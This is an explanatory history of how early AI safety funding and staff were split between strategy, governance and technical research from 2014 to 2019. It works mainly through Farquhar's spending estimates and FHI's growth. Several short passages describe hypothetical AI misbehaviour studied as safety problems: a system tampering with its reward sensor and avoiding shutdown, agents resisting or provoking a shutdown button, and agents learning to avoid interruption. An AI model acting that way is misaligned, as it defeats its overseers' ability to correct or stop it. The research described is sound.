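# How much of early AI safety went to strategy, forecasting and governance rather than technical research, 2014–2019

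## What strategy groups did and why counting them matters

Between 2014 and 2019, the field of AI safety, which works to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence, consisted of a few organisations and some researchers in universities and AI companies. Most of the organisations were connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the field did technical work on AI systems. Others asked when very capable AI might arrive, what it would do to the world, and how governments and companies should handle it. Accounts of the field often describe its early years as heavy on theory and light on experiments. The accuracy of that description depends a good deal on whether one counts the people who asked these wider questions, and how one classifies their work.

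Five organisations matter most. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 under another name, and it did mostly mathematical research on how to make very capable AI safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-run future, including advanced AI. AI Impacts, a small research project that began in 2014, collected evidence on how AI would develop. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), also founded in 2014, ran a three-year research grant programme, funded mostly by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the field's largest funder in these years. The founding dates appear in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, a secondary source.

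### The kinds of work

Technical research is work on building AI systems that are safe, or checking that they are. Holden Karnofsky gave an example for readers without a technical background in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The AI company DeepMind built one that played Atari games very well, with the score as its reward. Outside a game, a far more capable system might find it easier to alter the sensor that reports its reward so that it always reads the maximum, and then avoid being switched off. This would formally solve the problem the designers set. Testing might never reveal this, because only a sophisticated system with access to the real world could behave this way. The technical task is to design a system that pursues the intended goal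 instead of a high sensor reading.

Some researchers approached such problems through formal theory, using mathematics and logic to study idealized agents rather than running experiments on learning systems. Nate Soares and colleagues studied an agent with a shutdown button, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of value from finishing its task. If it values shutdown at 2 units, it has a reason to resist the button, and if it values shutdown at 15, it has a reason to provoke its overseers into pressing it. Setting the value at exactly 10 makes the agent indifferent between finishing and being shut down, but gives it a reason to gamble. A plan with even odds of yielding 20 or 0 is then worth 15 on average, because the agent can force a shutdown and get 10 whenever the gamble fails.

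Experimental machine learning involves training or testing actual learning systems. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues built very simple simulated environments, each posing one safety problem, such as reward gaming or harmful side effects, and ran leading algorithms of the time in them. Burden and colleagues report that the algorithms did very poorly on the safety problems.

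Strategy work covers macrostrategy, forecasting and governance. Macrostrategy was FHI's name for research on which long-run considerations should guide humanity's choices. The best-known example is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that AI capabilities may jump suddenly and leave one system able to dominate the world. Almost any goal would give such a system reasons to gather resources and resist interference, so building it without great care would end in catastrophe. If this argument is right, it affects what humanity should do first, but it is neither a theorem nor a test of a trained system.

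Forecasting is research on when AI capabilities will arrive, how fast, and with what effects. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for cases of sudden, discontinuous progress and concluded that they were rare. That result bears directly on the first step in Bostrom's argument. It does not rule out a sudden jump in AI, but it means that anyone who expects one needs specific reasons why AI should differ from most technologies.

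Governance work is research and advice on the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. One subject was publication norms. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it at first held back the full version. According to Timelines Wiki, this started a discussion about what developers should disclose. Improving the model could not settle that question, because it concerns how developers should act.

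These categories fit pieces of work better than they fit people or organisations. *What just happened?*, a critical history by former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, follows the career of Paul Christiano, who wrote several papers of formal theory, argued in 2018 that AI would take off slowly (a forecast), and worked at OpenAI on training systems from human feedback (experimental machine learning). MIRI is also hard to place. In a 2016 talk, which FLI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI researcher presented a project on advanced systems that resemble present-day machine learning. MIRI therefore did not work only on abstract agents, although this project was a research agenda about learning systems and not yet an experiment on one.

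### Who calls the early field theoretical, and what they mean

Burden and colleagues make the claim most plainly, contrasting the growing body of empirical research with the "largely theoretical work pre-2014". They attribute the change to the success of deep learning and the attention that *Superintelligence* drew. Their theoretical era includes Yudkowsky's designs for a benevolent AI and Bostrom's philosophy, so "theoretical" covers much non-mathematical argument. Their chapter is a narrative that uses chosen examples and doesn't count papers or people. It also places the theoretical era before 2014, which would make 2014–2019 a transition period.

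In June 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of five problems that researchers could study in existing machine learning systems. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, announced it in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) and called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". He had a reason to stress the contrast, and "discussion" covers more than research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) similarly says that the field began with philosophers, among whom it includes both Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and that *Concrete Problems* turned their concerns into a technical agenda.

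Ngo means something narrower. He describes a "partial paradigm shift towards a more pragmatic and empirical approach" around the time of OpenAI's founding in 2015 and Open Philanthropy's entry into the field. He contrasts this approach mainly with MIRI's formal theoretical research on the foundations of agency, and very little with Bostrom's book or FHI's other work.

Both meanings appear in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series based on interviews with 17 people in the field. In one instalment, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, nine interviewees worried that the movement had relied too much on theoretical arguments, namely those in Yudkowsky's essays and in *Superintelligence*. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, by contrast, doubted the value of particular mathematical research programmes. Evan Hubinger agreed that MIRI's early research was theoretical but disputed that MIRI was to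 blame, because no highly capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on. A reader replied that some experiments had been possible years earlier, which would make the shortage of experiments partly a choice. The reader's examples were looking for ways to defeat Go-playing programs soon after the release of Leela Zero in 2017 and studying the inner workings of narrower models.

These interviews are weak evidence about how early AI safety work was divided between strategy and technical research. The interviewer approached only people who took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and found nobody at MIRI available to answer the criticism of it. Three interviewees said the movement had long underrated public outreach and policy, and the write-up adds that most people in AI safety once considered governance a dead end. This is some evidence against a large role for strategy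 work, and it would mean that most early strategy work was macrostrategy and forecasting.

Surveys of the published literature give a different picture. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 on topics ranging from model interpretability and attack robustness to AI ethics and policy. "Machine learning" was the most common keyword on technique, with 3,052 uses, and "deep learning" had 1,910. Interpretability contributed most to the field's growth, and there were hardly any policy papers before 2018. The 2025 review *AI Safety for Everyone* also finds an "emphasis on empirical validation" and puts purely philosophical research in a separate category.

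Neither survey refutes the claim, because each covers a much larger population than the few organisations that Ngo and the interviewees had in mind. Juric and colleagues counted more technical papers in *Expert Systems with Applications* (249) than in any other journal. They acknowledge that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only as preprints or on blogs, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research. A keyword in a paper also doesn't prove that the paper reports an experiment. The surveys do establish that "AI safety" in the wide sense was never mainly theory, so the claim can only be about the smaller community concerned with advanced AI.

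Within that community, the main question is how to classify a book like *Superintelligence*. The interviewees treated it as a prime example of theory, and Karnofsky as an example of strategic work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) divides safety research into non-empirical research on harms, empirical research on understanding current systems, and empirical research on preventing harm from them. That scheme would group Bostrom's book with the shutdown-button mathematics, but AI Impacts' work on the history of technology fits badly because it uses data without experimenting on an AI system. It is cleaner to separate experimental machine learning from everything else. The non-experimental share is then formal theory plus strategy work, divided by technical research plus strategy work.

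### Open Philanthropy's case in 2016

Funders distinguished between technical and strategic work early. Open Philanthropy began working on AI safety in 2015 and made it a major priority in 2016. Karnofsky defended the decision on the grounds of importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether useful work was possible). He estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was most concerned that people might misuse the technology, or that a capable system might cause a catastrophic accident by pursuing a badly specified goal.

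He described the existing organisations as either following a technical research agenda or "highlighting strategic considerations", and gave Bostrom's work at FHI as an example of the second. He thought too little dedicated technical work was being done for the number of open questions. He also wanted more institutions with policy expertise to work through scenarios for transformative AI, ask how governments, companies and researchers should react, and look for signs that a given scenario was becoming more likely.

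He was more confident about technical research, where he could list problems ready for study, such as teaching systems human values and making them robust to unfamiliar inputs. He felt only "preliminarily" that there was useful work to do in strategic and policy analysis, and he thought funding it could backfire. People paid to think about misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which could lead to premature regulation. He was still interested in supporting credible public analysis of whether and when governments should intervene, even if it amounted to a case against regulation for the foreseeable future. He planned to fund technical challenges and strategic analysis as separate categories, along with existing groups and "pipeline building" (fellowships and similar programmes).

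The post is good evidence that the largest funder recognised two kinds of work before it made most of its grants. It doesn't show how the funder later divided its money between them, and Karnofsky wrote that the commitment for 2016 was mainly senior staff time. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Alexander Berger and Oehlsen later listed Open Philanthropy's early priorities as academic research, institutions to study policy responses, and talent pipelines. Talent programmes make it hard to calculate how much went to each kind of work, because a fellowship may produce a machine learning researcher or a policy analyst.

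### Shares, denominators and multi-year grants

The choice of denominator can change a share as much as the facts do. For example, a hypothetical field spends $2 million in one year on formal theory, $3 million on experimental machine learning, $3 million on strategy work, and $2 million on training and events. The last column adds an AI company's safety team, which spends another $12 million on experiments.

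| Measure | Without the company | With the company |
|---|---|---|
| Formal theory as a share of technical research | 2/5 = 40% | 2/17 = 12% |
| Strategy share of technical research plus strategy work | 3/8 = 38% | 3/20 = 15% |
| Strategy share of all spending | 3/10 = 30% | 3/22 = 14% |
| Non-experimental share | 5/8 = 63% | 5/20 = 25% |

One person could correctly call this field 40% theoretical and another 63%. If the company's team counts as part of the field, both figures fall steeply, even without any cut in theorists' funding.

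The table also illustrates a point of arithmetic. Write F for formal theory, E for experimental machine learning and S for strategy work. Formal theory makes up F/(F+E) of technical research, and the non-experimental share is (F+S)/(F+E+S). The second fraction exceeds the first by

SE / [(F+E)(F+E+S)],

which is never negative. Counting strategy work on the non-experimental side therefore cannot lower the figure, whatever the real numbers are. Only the size of the increase is open to evidence, and it depends on how large strategy work was relative to the rest.

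The strategy share in a given year also depends on whether grants are counted by commitments or by spending. A commitment is the full sum a funder promises at the award, while spending is what the recipient uses in a given year. If a funder awards a strategy group $10 million for five years and gives a technical group $2 million in each of those years, the strategy share of commitments is 10/12, or 83%, in the first year and zero in each of the next four. If both groups spend $2 million a year, the strategy share of spending is 50% every year. Over the whole five years, both methods count $10 million for each group.

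Grant commitments and spending differ when a count ends partway through a grant. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A tally of commitments for 2014–2019 includes all $55 million, but at an even pace the centre would have spent no more than $11 million by the end of 2019. Yearly budget estimates, such as those for 2014–2017, measure spending, so adding full grant totals to them would overstate the work groups did in the period counted.

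## Estimates of yearly spending, 2014–2017

Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* is the main estimate of early AI safety spending that separates strategy work from technical research year by year. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, published it on its blog in February 2017, and AI Impacts reposted it later that month. Farquhar also released the spreadsheet behind his figures. Each of its 45 lines lists a programme, its budget for each year and usually a note on where the number came from.

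Farquhar wanted to see how the field had changed since *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and where it might have blind spots. He measured spending because it is more objective and easier to assess than staff or research output, though he granted that those might matter more.

### How Farquhar counted

Farquhar included projects that described themselves as AI safety work, or that people in the field pointed out to him. All of them aimed explicitly at reducing existential risk from machine superintelligence. Where an organisation worked on AI safety only part of the time, he used its list of projects to estimate how much of its budget to count. He left out policy work on near-term AI, as well as general computer science research on verification, auditing and transparency if the researchers did it for other reasons.

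Farquhar tried to count money in the year when the work took place, so his figures estimate spending rather than commitments. For most groups he used the annual budget. The FLI grants were harder to count because FLI awarded them in 2015 for projects lasting several years. He assumed that recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. A grant of $200,000 would add $74,000 to the 2016 total and $62,000 to the 2017 total. He took the percentages from aggregate data and warned that they would be wrong for individual grants.

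AI companies did not publish safety budgets, so Farquhar asked some of their researchers, and others outside industry, how much time people at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI spent on safety. He then multiplied by $300,000 per full-time researcher, meant to cover salary, overheads and computing. DeepMind's $1.00 million for 2016 therefore represents a little over three full-time researchers, and Google Brain's $0.15 million represents half of one.

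He sorted the projects into fields by reading the abstracts of the FLI grants and the websites of the other projects. He thought he might have misclassified some small projects but had probably classified the large blocks of money correctly. The figures for 2017 are forecasts from the start of that year, and he called them "a very loose guess".

Under this method, whether a project counts as AI safety depends partly on who funded it. The estimate includes a Carnegie Mellon University project on faster verification of AI-based physical systems because it had an FLI grant. A similar project with a government grant and no stated interest in superintelligence would not count. Most of the academic technical research in the estimate was included because of FLI grants, so FLI's choices strongly affect how large technical research looks.

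### Strategy grew, but technical research grew faster

The table gives Farquhar's figures in millions of dollars. The last two rows are calculations from them.

| Field | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, academic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, industry | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, non-profit | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| All technical research | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
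| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | not given |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |
| Strategy share of the total | 46% | 28% | 23% | 24% |
| Strategy share of technical research plus strategy | 46% | 28% | 24% | 27% |

By this count, the field consisted of two organisations in 2014. MIRI spent $0.95 million on technical research and FHI spent $0.80 million on strategy, so the 46% for that year is FHI's share of their combined spending.

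The strategy share then halved in two years, although strategy spending nearly doubled. Technical spending grew almost fivefold, from $0.95 million to $4.66 million. Companies accounted for $1.60 million of that $3.71 million increase, universities for $1.22 million, and non-profits, almost entirely MIRI, for $0.89 million. Strategy spending grew by $0.70 million, about 15% of the field's total growth. No strategy group closed or shrank much, but two new kinds of employer entered the field, and both hired mainly for technical work.

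This worried Farquhar. He wrote that funding for non-technical work was lagging behind the growth of the field. He suggested that one cause was the difficulty of producing more strategy researchers, since the training they need is harder to specify than the training technical researchers need. He expected gaps in communication among safety teams, between those teams and other AI researchers, and in advice to policy-makers on long-run strategy. He proposed a PhD or master's course in AI strategy and policy at an existing university. At the time, FHI, together with a centre it ran, was the only large group doing such work. A team at Yale studying the global politics of AI was just starting, mostly on low or no pay.

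The strategy share may have fallen partly because some researchers became more expensive, rather than because effort shifted. Farquhar noted that several important researchers had moved from MIRI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI, where they cost more, and that this raised spending by more than it raised output. In his model, a lightly funded researcher who joined OpenAI might cost about ten times as much. The increase seems smaller for MIRI researchers, based on his own figures. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016 and a budget of $1.75 million, which is $250,000 per fellow including the organisation's other costs, not far below the $300,000 he assumed for industry.

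Strategy's share also falls when all industry spending is excluded, but less steeply. It is then 46% of the remaining spending in 2014, 36% in 2015, 30% in 2016 and 31% in 2017.

### What the strategy money paid for

Farquhar's spreadsheet has ten strategy lines. Amounts are again in millions of dollars.

| Strategy line | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, macrostrategy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
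| Strategic AI Research Centre | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harvard, mechanism design for AI architectures | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| University of Michigan, AI threats to the financial system | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
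| Stanford, optimal transition to an AI economy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Global Politics of AI, Yale | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| AI Impacts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cornell, scaling up AI systems | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The Strategic AI Research Centre was an FHI project that received money from Musk and Open Philanthropy through FLI. The two FHI lines make up most of the strategy spending in this estimate: all of it in 2014 and 2015, $1.20 million of the $1.50 million in 2016, and $1.80 million of the $2.14 million forecast for 2017. The AI Impacts line is just over 1% of the 2016 strategy total and is listed under MIRI because MIRI handled the project's money.

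The 2017 forecast depends even more on one figure, FHI's macrostrategy budget. Farquhar expected strategy spending to rise by $0.64 million that year, and $0.60 million of that was FHI's budget growing from $0.70 million to $1.30 million. He listed the source for FHI's figures only as "Conversation".

Several of the smaller lines could be classified differently. Mechanism design is a branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested participants produce a good overall result. Applied to the parts of an AI system, it looks more like technical research than strategy. The Cornell project aimed to forecast how AI systems scale up, but its method was technical and drew on computational complexity, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to solve. Michigan's work on threats to the financial system concerns harms that existing trading software could already cause, so it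 may count as the near-term work that Farquhar meant to exclude.

Some projects outside the strategy category arguably belong in it. Farquhar listed an Oxford project to draft a code of ethics for AI research under ethics, though this is a form of governance work. He also listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a new centre at Cambridge, under ethics for a programme on "value alignment and policy implications". The centre's line grows from $0.05 million in 2016 to $0.50 million in the 2017 forecast, which is more than all the strategy lines outside FHI combined.

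### How far errors could move the share

About $2.32 million of the 2016 estimate, or 35% of all spending that year, rests on conversations and guesses. This total covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Yale, Google Brain and FHI's macrostrategy line. The source note for OpenAI is a question about whether one researcher worked on safety full-time and another half-time. The DeepMind figure is "estimated loosely" from one existing researcher and three new hires, the note for Yale is "Guess", and the Google Brain figure came from informal conversations.

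The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest of Farquhar's figures. The alternative values are illustrations, chosen to be large enough to matter but still believable.

| Assumption | Strategy share, 2016 | Strategy share, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 23% | 24% |
| An industry researcher costs $150,000 | 26% | 27% |
| An industry researcher costs $600,000 | 18% | 19% |
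| A quarter of the money in the two FHI lines went to technical research | 18% | 19% |
| The Harvard, Cornell and Michigan projects are not strategy | 21% | 22% |
| The Cambridge centre and the Oxford code of ethics are strategy | 24% | 29% |
| FHI's macrostrategy budget does not grow in 2017 | no change | 18% |

FHI's budget affects these estimates most. Farquhar wrote that its work in 2014 was macrostrategy "with limited technical work", yet he assigned the whole budget to strategy. If a quarter of it was technical, strategy's share of spending in 2014 drops from 46% to 34%. The later shares drop too, so the downward trend remains. The amount he attributed to FHI is plausible. FHI spent about £1.1 million in 2016, or roughly $1.4 million, and his two lines for it total $1.20 million. That leaves little for FHI's work on risks other than AI, which suggests that his figure is, if anything,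 a bit high.

The DeepMind figure for 2016 also looks high. Farquhar says that most of the three or four safety researchers there joined right at the end of the year, but $1.00 million is enough to pay more than three people for the full year. If DeepMind's spending had stayed at its 2015 level of $0.40 million, the strategy share would be 25%.

The assumed timing of FLI grant spending hardly affects the strategy share, though Farquhar listed it among his main caveats. FLI's smaller grants were split between strategy and technical projects in proportions not far from those of the field as a whole, so moving them between years raises or lowers strategy spending and total spending together. The 2016 strategy share would have been about 26% if recipients had spent none of this money that year, and about 21% if they had spent twice as much as he assumed.

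A larger issue is whether to count the FLI-funded academics at all. A reader who thinks most of them were doing ordinary computer science could remove the academic technical row, which would make strategy 28% of the total in both 2016 and 2017.

#### Inconsistencies in the published figures

For 2017, the article's table adds up to $9.09 million, but a chart heading gives $10.5 million. Most of the gap comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that taught reasoning skills and had recently turned towards AI risk. Its 2017 budget was not yet public, so Farquhar left it out of the table and assumed $1 million for the chart. The remaining gap of about $0.4 million is unexplained. The strategy share for 2017 is 24% of the smaller total or 20% of the larger one.

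The labels on the ethics and outreach rows of the published table are almost certainly swapped. In the spreadsheet, the 2017 ethics lines add up to $1.10 million, nearly all of it for the Cambridge centre and a new ethics programme at Carnegie Mellon, and the outreach lines add up to $0.16 million. The table shows these two figures the other way round. The 2016 figures are probably swapped too, but they are so close that it makes little difference.

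The swapped labels don't affect the strategy row's share. They matter if AI ethics counts as governance, because correcting them raises the combined share of strategy and ethics in the 2017 forecast from 25% to 36%.

Two statements in the text also fail to match the data. Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table shows growth of 61%, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million. The two FHI lines alone grew by 29%. The itemised figures are the better guide, since each can be checked against a named programme. If the 20% figure were right, strategy would have had only about 18% of the money in 2016. Farquhar also wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes that year, but the spreadsheet's 45 lines cover little more than 30 different organisations. A reader who asked for the list of 50 in the comments got no answer.

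#### Work that the estimate leaves out

The estimates leave out some strategy groups for some or all of the period. They include no spending by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute before 2016, although Farquhar called it the main long-standing strategy centre working on AI. The institute's 2015 budget for all risks was only about $98,000, and counting all of it would raise that year's strategy share from 28% to 30%. The estimates also omit AI Impacts' spending in its first two years.

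The estimates have no line for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had a budget of about £750,000 (close to $1 million) in 2017 for work on several kinds of catastrophe. If a little under half of that went to AI, and none of that AI spending was already counted under the Strategic AI Research Centre, the strategy share for 2017 would be about 27%.

Near-term policy work is a much bigger unknown. Farquhar noted that many people from outside the AI safety community were moving into it but had produced little so far. He also mentioned that the MIT Media Lab had just announced a $27 million centre whose plans were still unclear. If a centre of that size had spent $2 million on governance in 2017, and he had counted it, the strategy share would have risen to 37%.

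But a wider boundary would bring in technical work too. A count that included AI policy researchers with no interest in superintelligence would have to include researchers on software verification and machine learning robustness on the same terms. The large surveys of the published literature suggest that universities and companies employed many of these technical researchers. Farquhar avoided the problem by requiring an explicit concern with superintelligence, so his shares are only meaningful for the community that meets that condition.

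Errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain the fall in the strategy share within that community. To keep its 46% share in 2016, with other spending as estimated, strategy would have needed about $4.3 million, nearly three times what Farquhar found. No omission or misclassification among explicit AI safety groups comes close to making up the difference. The size of the share is less certain than its fall. Each single change considered here leaves the 2016 share between 18% and 28%. The range is wider for 2017 because a few forecasts for new or growing centres make up so much of the strategy and ethics money.

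### Later estimates for 2018 and 2019

No later estimate divided the field the way Farquhar's did. He said little about 2018 except to warn that the current academic grants of FHI and the FLI recipients would end that year, which could cause a sudden drop in funding.

The most frequently cited figure for the end of the period is $40 million for 2019, from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. The article compared AI with global health, animal welfare and other causes, and AI received about 10% of the $416 million total. The estimate dates from early 2020, and the author called all the figures extremely rough and did not check them with the people involved.

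Most of the $40 million is an average of Open Philanthropy's AI grants from 2017 to 2019, with minor adjustments. 80,000 Hours averaged over three years because the funder often made grants that lasted three years or more, so a single year could be misleadingly high or low. The rest is a share of a guessed $30 million a year from other donors to long-term causes and the effective altruism movement. The author guessed this total by roughly adding up donations from the medium-sized donors he knew of, and divided it among causes based on his impressions.

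Farquhar's $9.09 million and 80,000 Hours' $40 million can't be compared to show how fast spending grew over the two years between them, because they count different things. Farquhar counted what groups spent, including AI companies, while 80,000 Hours counted only what donors who identified with effective altruism gave, which excludes money that companies spent on their own safety teams. The field certainly grew, since MIRI alone spent about $6 million in 2019, more than Farquhar had forecast for all technical research in 2017.

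The $40 million is also not broken down by kind of research. A grant for machine learning experiments and a grant for a policy institute both count as "potential risks from AI". The 80,000 Hours estimate of labour has the same limitation, because the survey of people in effective altruism that it used put programmers and policy analysts in one category. The estimate was that about 430 highly engaged people worked in AI and that their work was worth $43 million a year. This assumed $100,000 each, a guess that the author said could be wrong by a factor of ten.

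The missing division could matter because one strategy grant may make up close to half of the $40 million average. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to CSET, the policy centre at Georgetown. 80,000 Hours did not list the grants behind its three-year average, so it is unclear whether CSET is among the AI grants. If the grant is included at full value, it contributes about $18 million a year, though CSET had not yet spent most of the award.

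Other totals are no more detailed. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, estimated spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million. That range includes the $40 million figure but is too wide to do much to confirm it. Later tallies of the main funders' grant databases give yearly figures, but they sort grants by cause, not by type of AI work.

The budgets of individual groups do not give a strategy share for 2018 or 2019 either. On the technical side, MIRI spent about $3.75 million in 2018 and $6 million in 2019, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley spent $1.45 million and then $2 million. On the strategy side, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute spent $140,000 and then $250,000. FHI, which had 80% of the strategy money in Farquhar's 2016 figures, did not supply comparable budgets. Open Philanthropy awarded it $13.4 million over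 three years in 2018, or about $4.5 million a year, largely but not only for AI safety. That annual amount is more than double Farquhar's forecast for all strategy work in 2017, so the strategy share for 2018 and 2019 depends heavily on how FHI's money was split between strategy and technical research.

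## The Future of Humanity Institute and its governance program

In Farquhar's estimate, FHI received most of the strategy money, so misclassifying its work would distort the figures for the whole field. The institute's own reviews and quarterly updates can be used to check the classification, because they list its researchers and describe what each was doing. They also show how the governance programme grew from a research group at Yale into FHI's largest team.

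### Four areas of research in 2016

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* divides the year's research into macrostrategy, technical AI safety, AI strategy and biosecurity.

Macrostrategy was the broadest area. In a January 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Tom Douglas described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. If ten laboratories could each publish a dangerous discovery, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do more good than harm, the chance that at least one would publish is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The paper's remedy is a principle of conformity, under which members give weight to the group's judgement as well as their own. The argument applies equally to AI developers and biologists. Other macrostrategy work, such as a paper on why humanity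 has seen no sign of alien civilisations, had no particular connection with AI.

On the technical side, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, explores how people could interrupt certain reinforcement learning agents repeatedly without the agents learning from the interruptions. An agent that earns less reward whenever an overseer stops it may otherwise learn to avoid being stopped. Jan Leike worked on formal theory, including a proof about how well a particular learning method performs in very general environments. Owain Evans led work closer to machine learning, including a paper on agents that can observe their reward only by accepting a penalty.

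FHI's work on AI strategy concerned how developers and governments should act. Bostrom wrote a paper on whether AI developers should share their research openly. Openness can build trust and speed up some kinds of work, but it also creates risks. Toby Ord drafted a study of the atomic bomb project and its lessons for AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, which later recommended a standing commission on AI. FHI believed it had a comparative advantage in AI strategy and planned to focus on it even more in 2017.

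In biosecurity, FHI hired Piers Millett, a former acting head of the United Nations unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. His work counts toward the institute's total but is neither AI strategy nor technical AI research.

### How many people worked in each area

FHI grew by a third in 2016, to around 24 people, which implies it had about 18 the year before. The total includes research associates and support staff, and the annual review does not break it down by area.

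The quarterly updates allow a rough division of researchers by type of work. The update for July to September 2016 (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016) describes the work of 11 researchers without grouping them. The January to March update (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017) and the *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017) group people under headings but put macrostrategy and AI strategy together. The update for July to September 2017 (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017) again lists people without headings. The table's first and last rows therefore sort researchers by the work the updates describe, and the middle rows follow FHI's headings. The counts leave out interns, students, and Leike after he moved to DeepMind.

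| Period | Macrostrategy and AI strategy | Of which AI strategy | Technical AI safety | Biosecurity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2016 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| January–March 2017 | 7 | not separated | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| April–June 2017 | 7 | not separated | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| July–September 2017 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 14 |

These counts include only people with something to report, so they can leave out staff. Carrick Flynn, whom FHI hired in 2016, is missing from the update for early 2017 but appears in the next one. The counts also leave out interns, and three of the four in the spring of 2017 worked on technical safety. Adding all four interns and Leike changes the strategy share from 7 of 11 researchers to 8 of 16. Still, all four updates show a technical team of three or four researchers and a larger number of people working on strategy in the broad sense.

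FHI also began technical work earlier than a budget labelled "macrostrategy" would suggest. Sandberg (2024) writes in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that it hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg was a long-serving member of staff and warns that his account is not unbiased, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate this detail.

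For later years, staff numbers are available only as a total, which Sandberg puts at around 40 at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. The best figures for any one area by then come from the governance programme.

### From a Yale research group to a centre at Oxford

Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale and a research associate of FHI. In 2016 he and Flynn set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which aimed to help researchers and political actors choose the best strategy for AI development. By the end of the year it had 11 research members and more than 30 volunteers. Those numbers exceed FHI's whole strategy staff, but most members worked for little or no pay, so headcount is a poor measure of the group's resources.

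Dafoe took a year's leave from Yale in 2017 to work at Oxford, where he and Flynn organised FHI's strategy team. He began writing a research agenda and, with Miles Brundage, prepared evidence for a House of Lords committee on AI. Ben Garfinkel was studying international governance, and Jade Leung joined as a doctoral student in international relations. FHI's technical team did not grow during the same months.

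The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI, 2018) announced the Governance of AI Program, co-directed by Bostrom and Dafoe, in its update for the last quarter of 2017. The program would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but focus mainly on advanced future systems. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists the launch twice, under late 2017 and February 2018. FHI's announcement supports the earlier date.

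According to Sandberg, the institute expanded into governance because it came to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough. Someone would still have to make sure developers used it, and competition could give them reasons not to. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* as a winner-takes-all race to build AI, in which each team has an incentive to cut back on safety to finish first.

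By the end of 2018 the programme had renamed itself the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), partly to signal its growth. It had five full-time researchers and two project managers, who together made up 1.5 full-time equivalents. A year later GovAI reported a core team of seven researchers and a network of 16 affiliates and collaborators. Its new summer fellowship drew more than 250 applications for five places, so a lack of applicants did not keep the team small. In 2020 GovAI had nine researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators.

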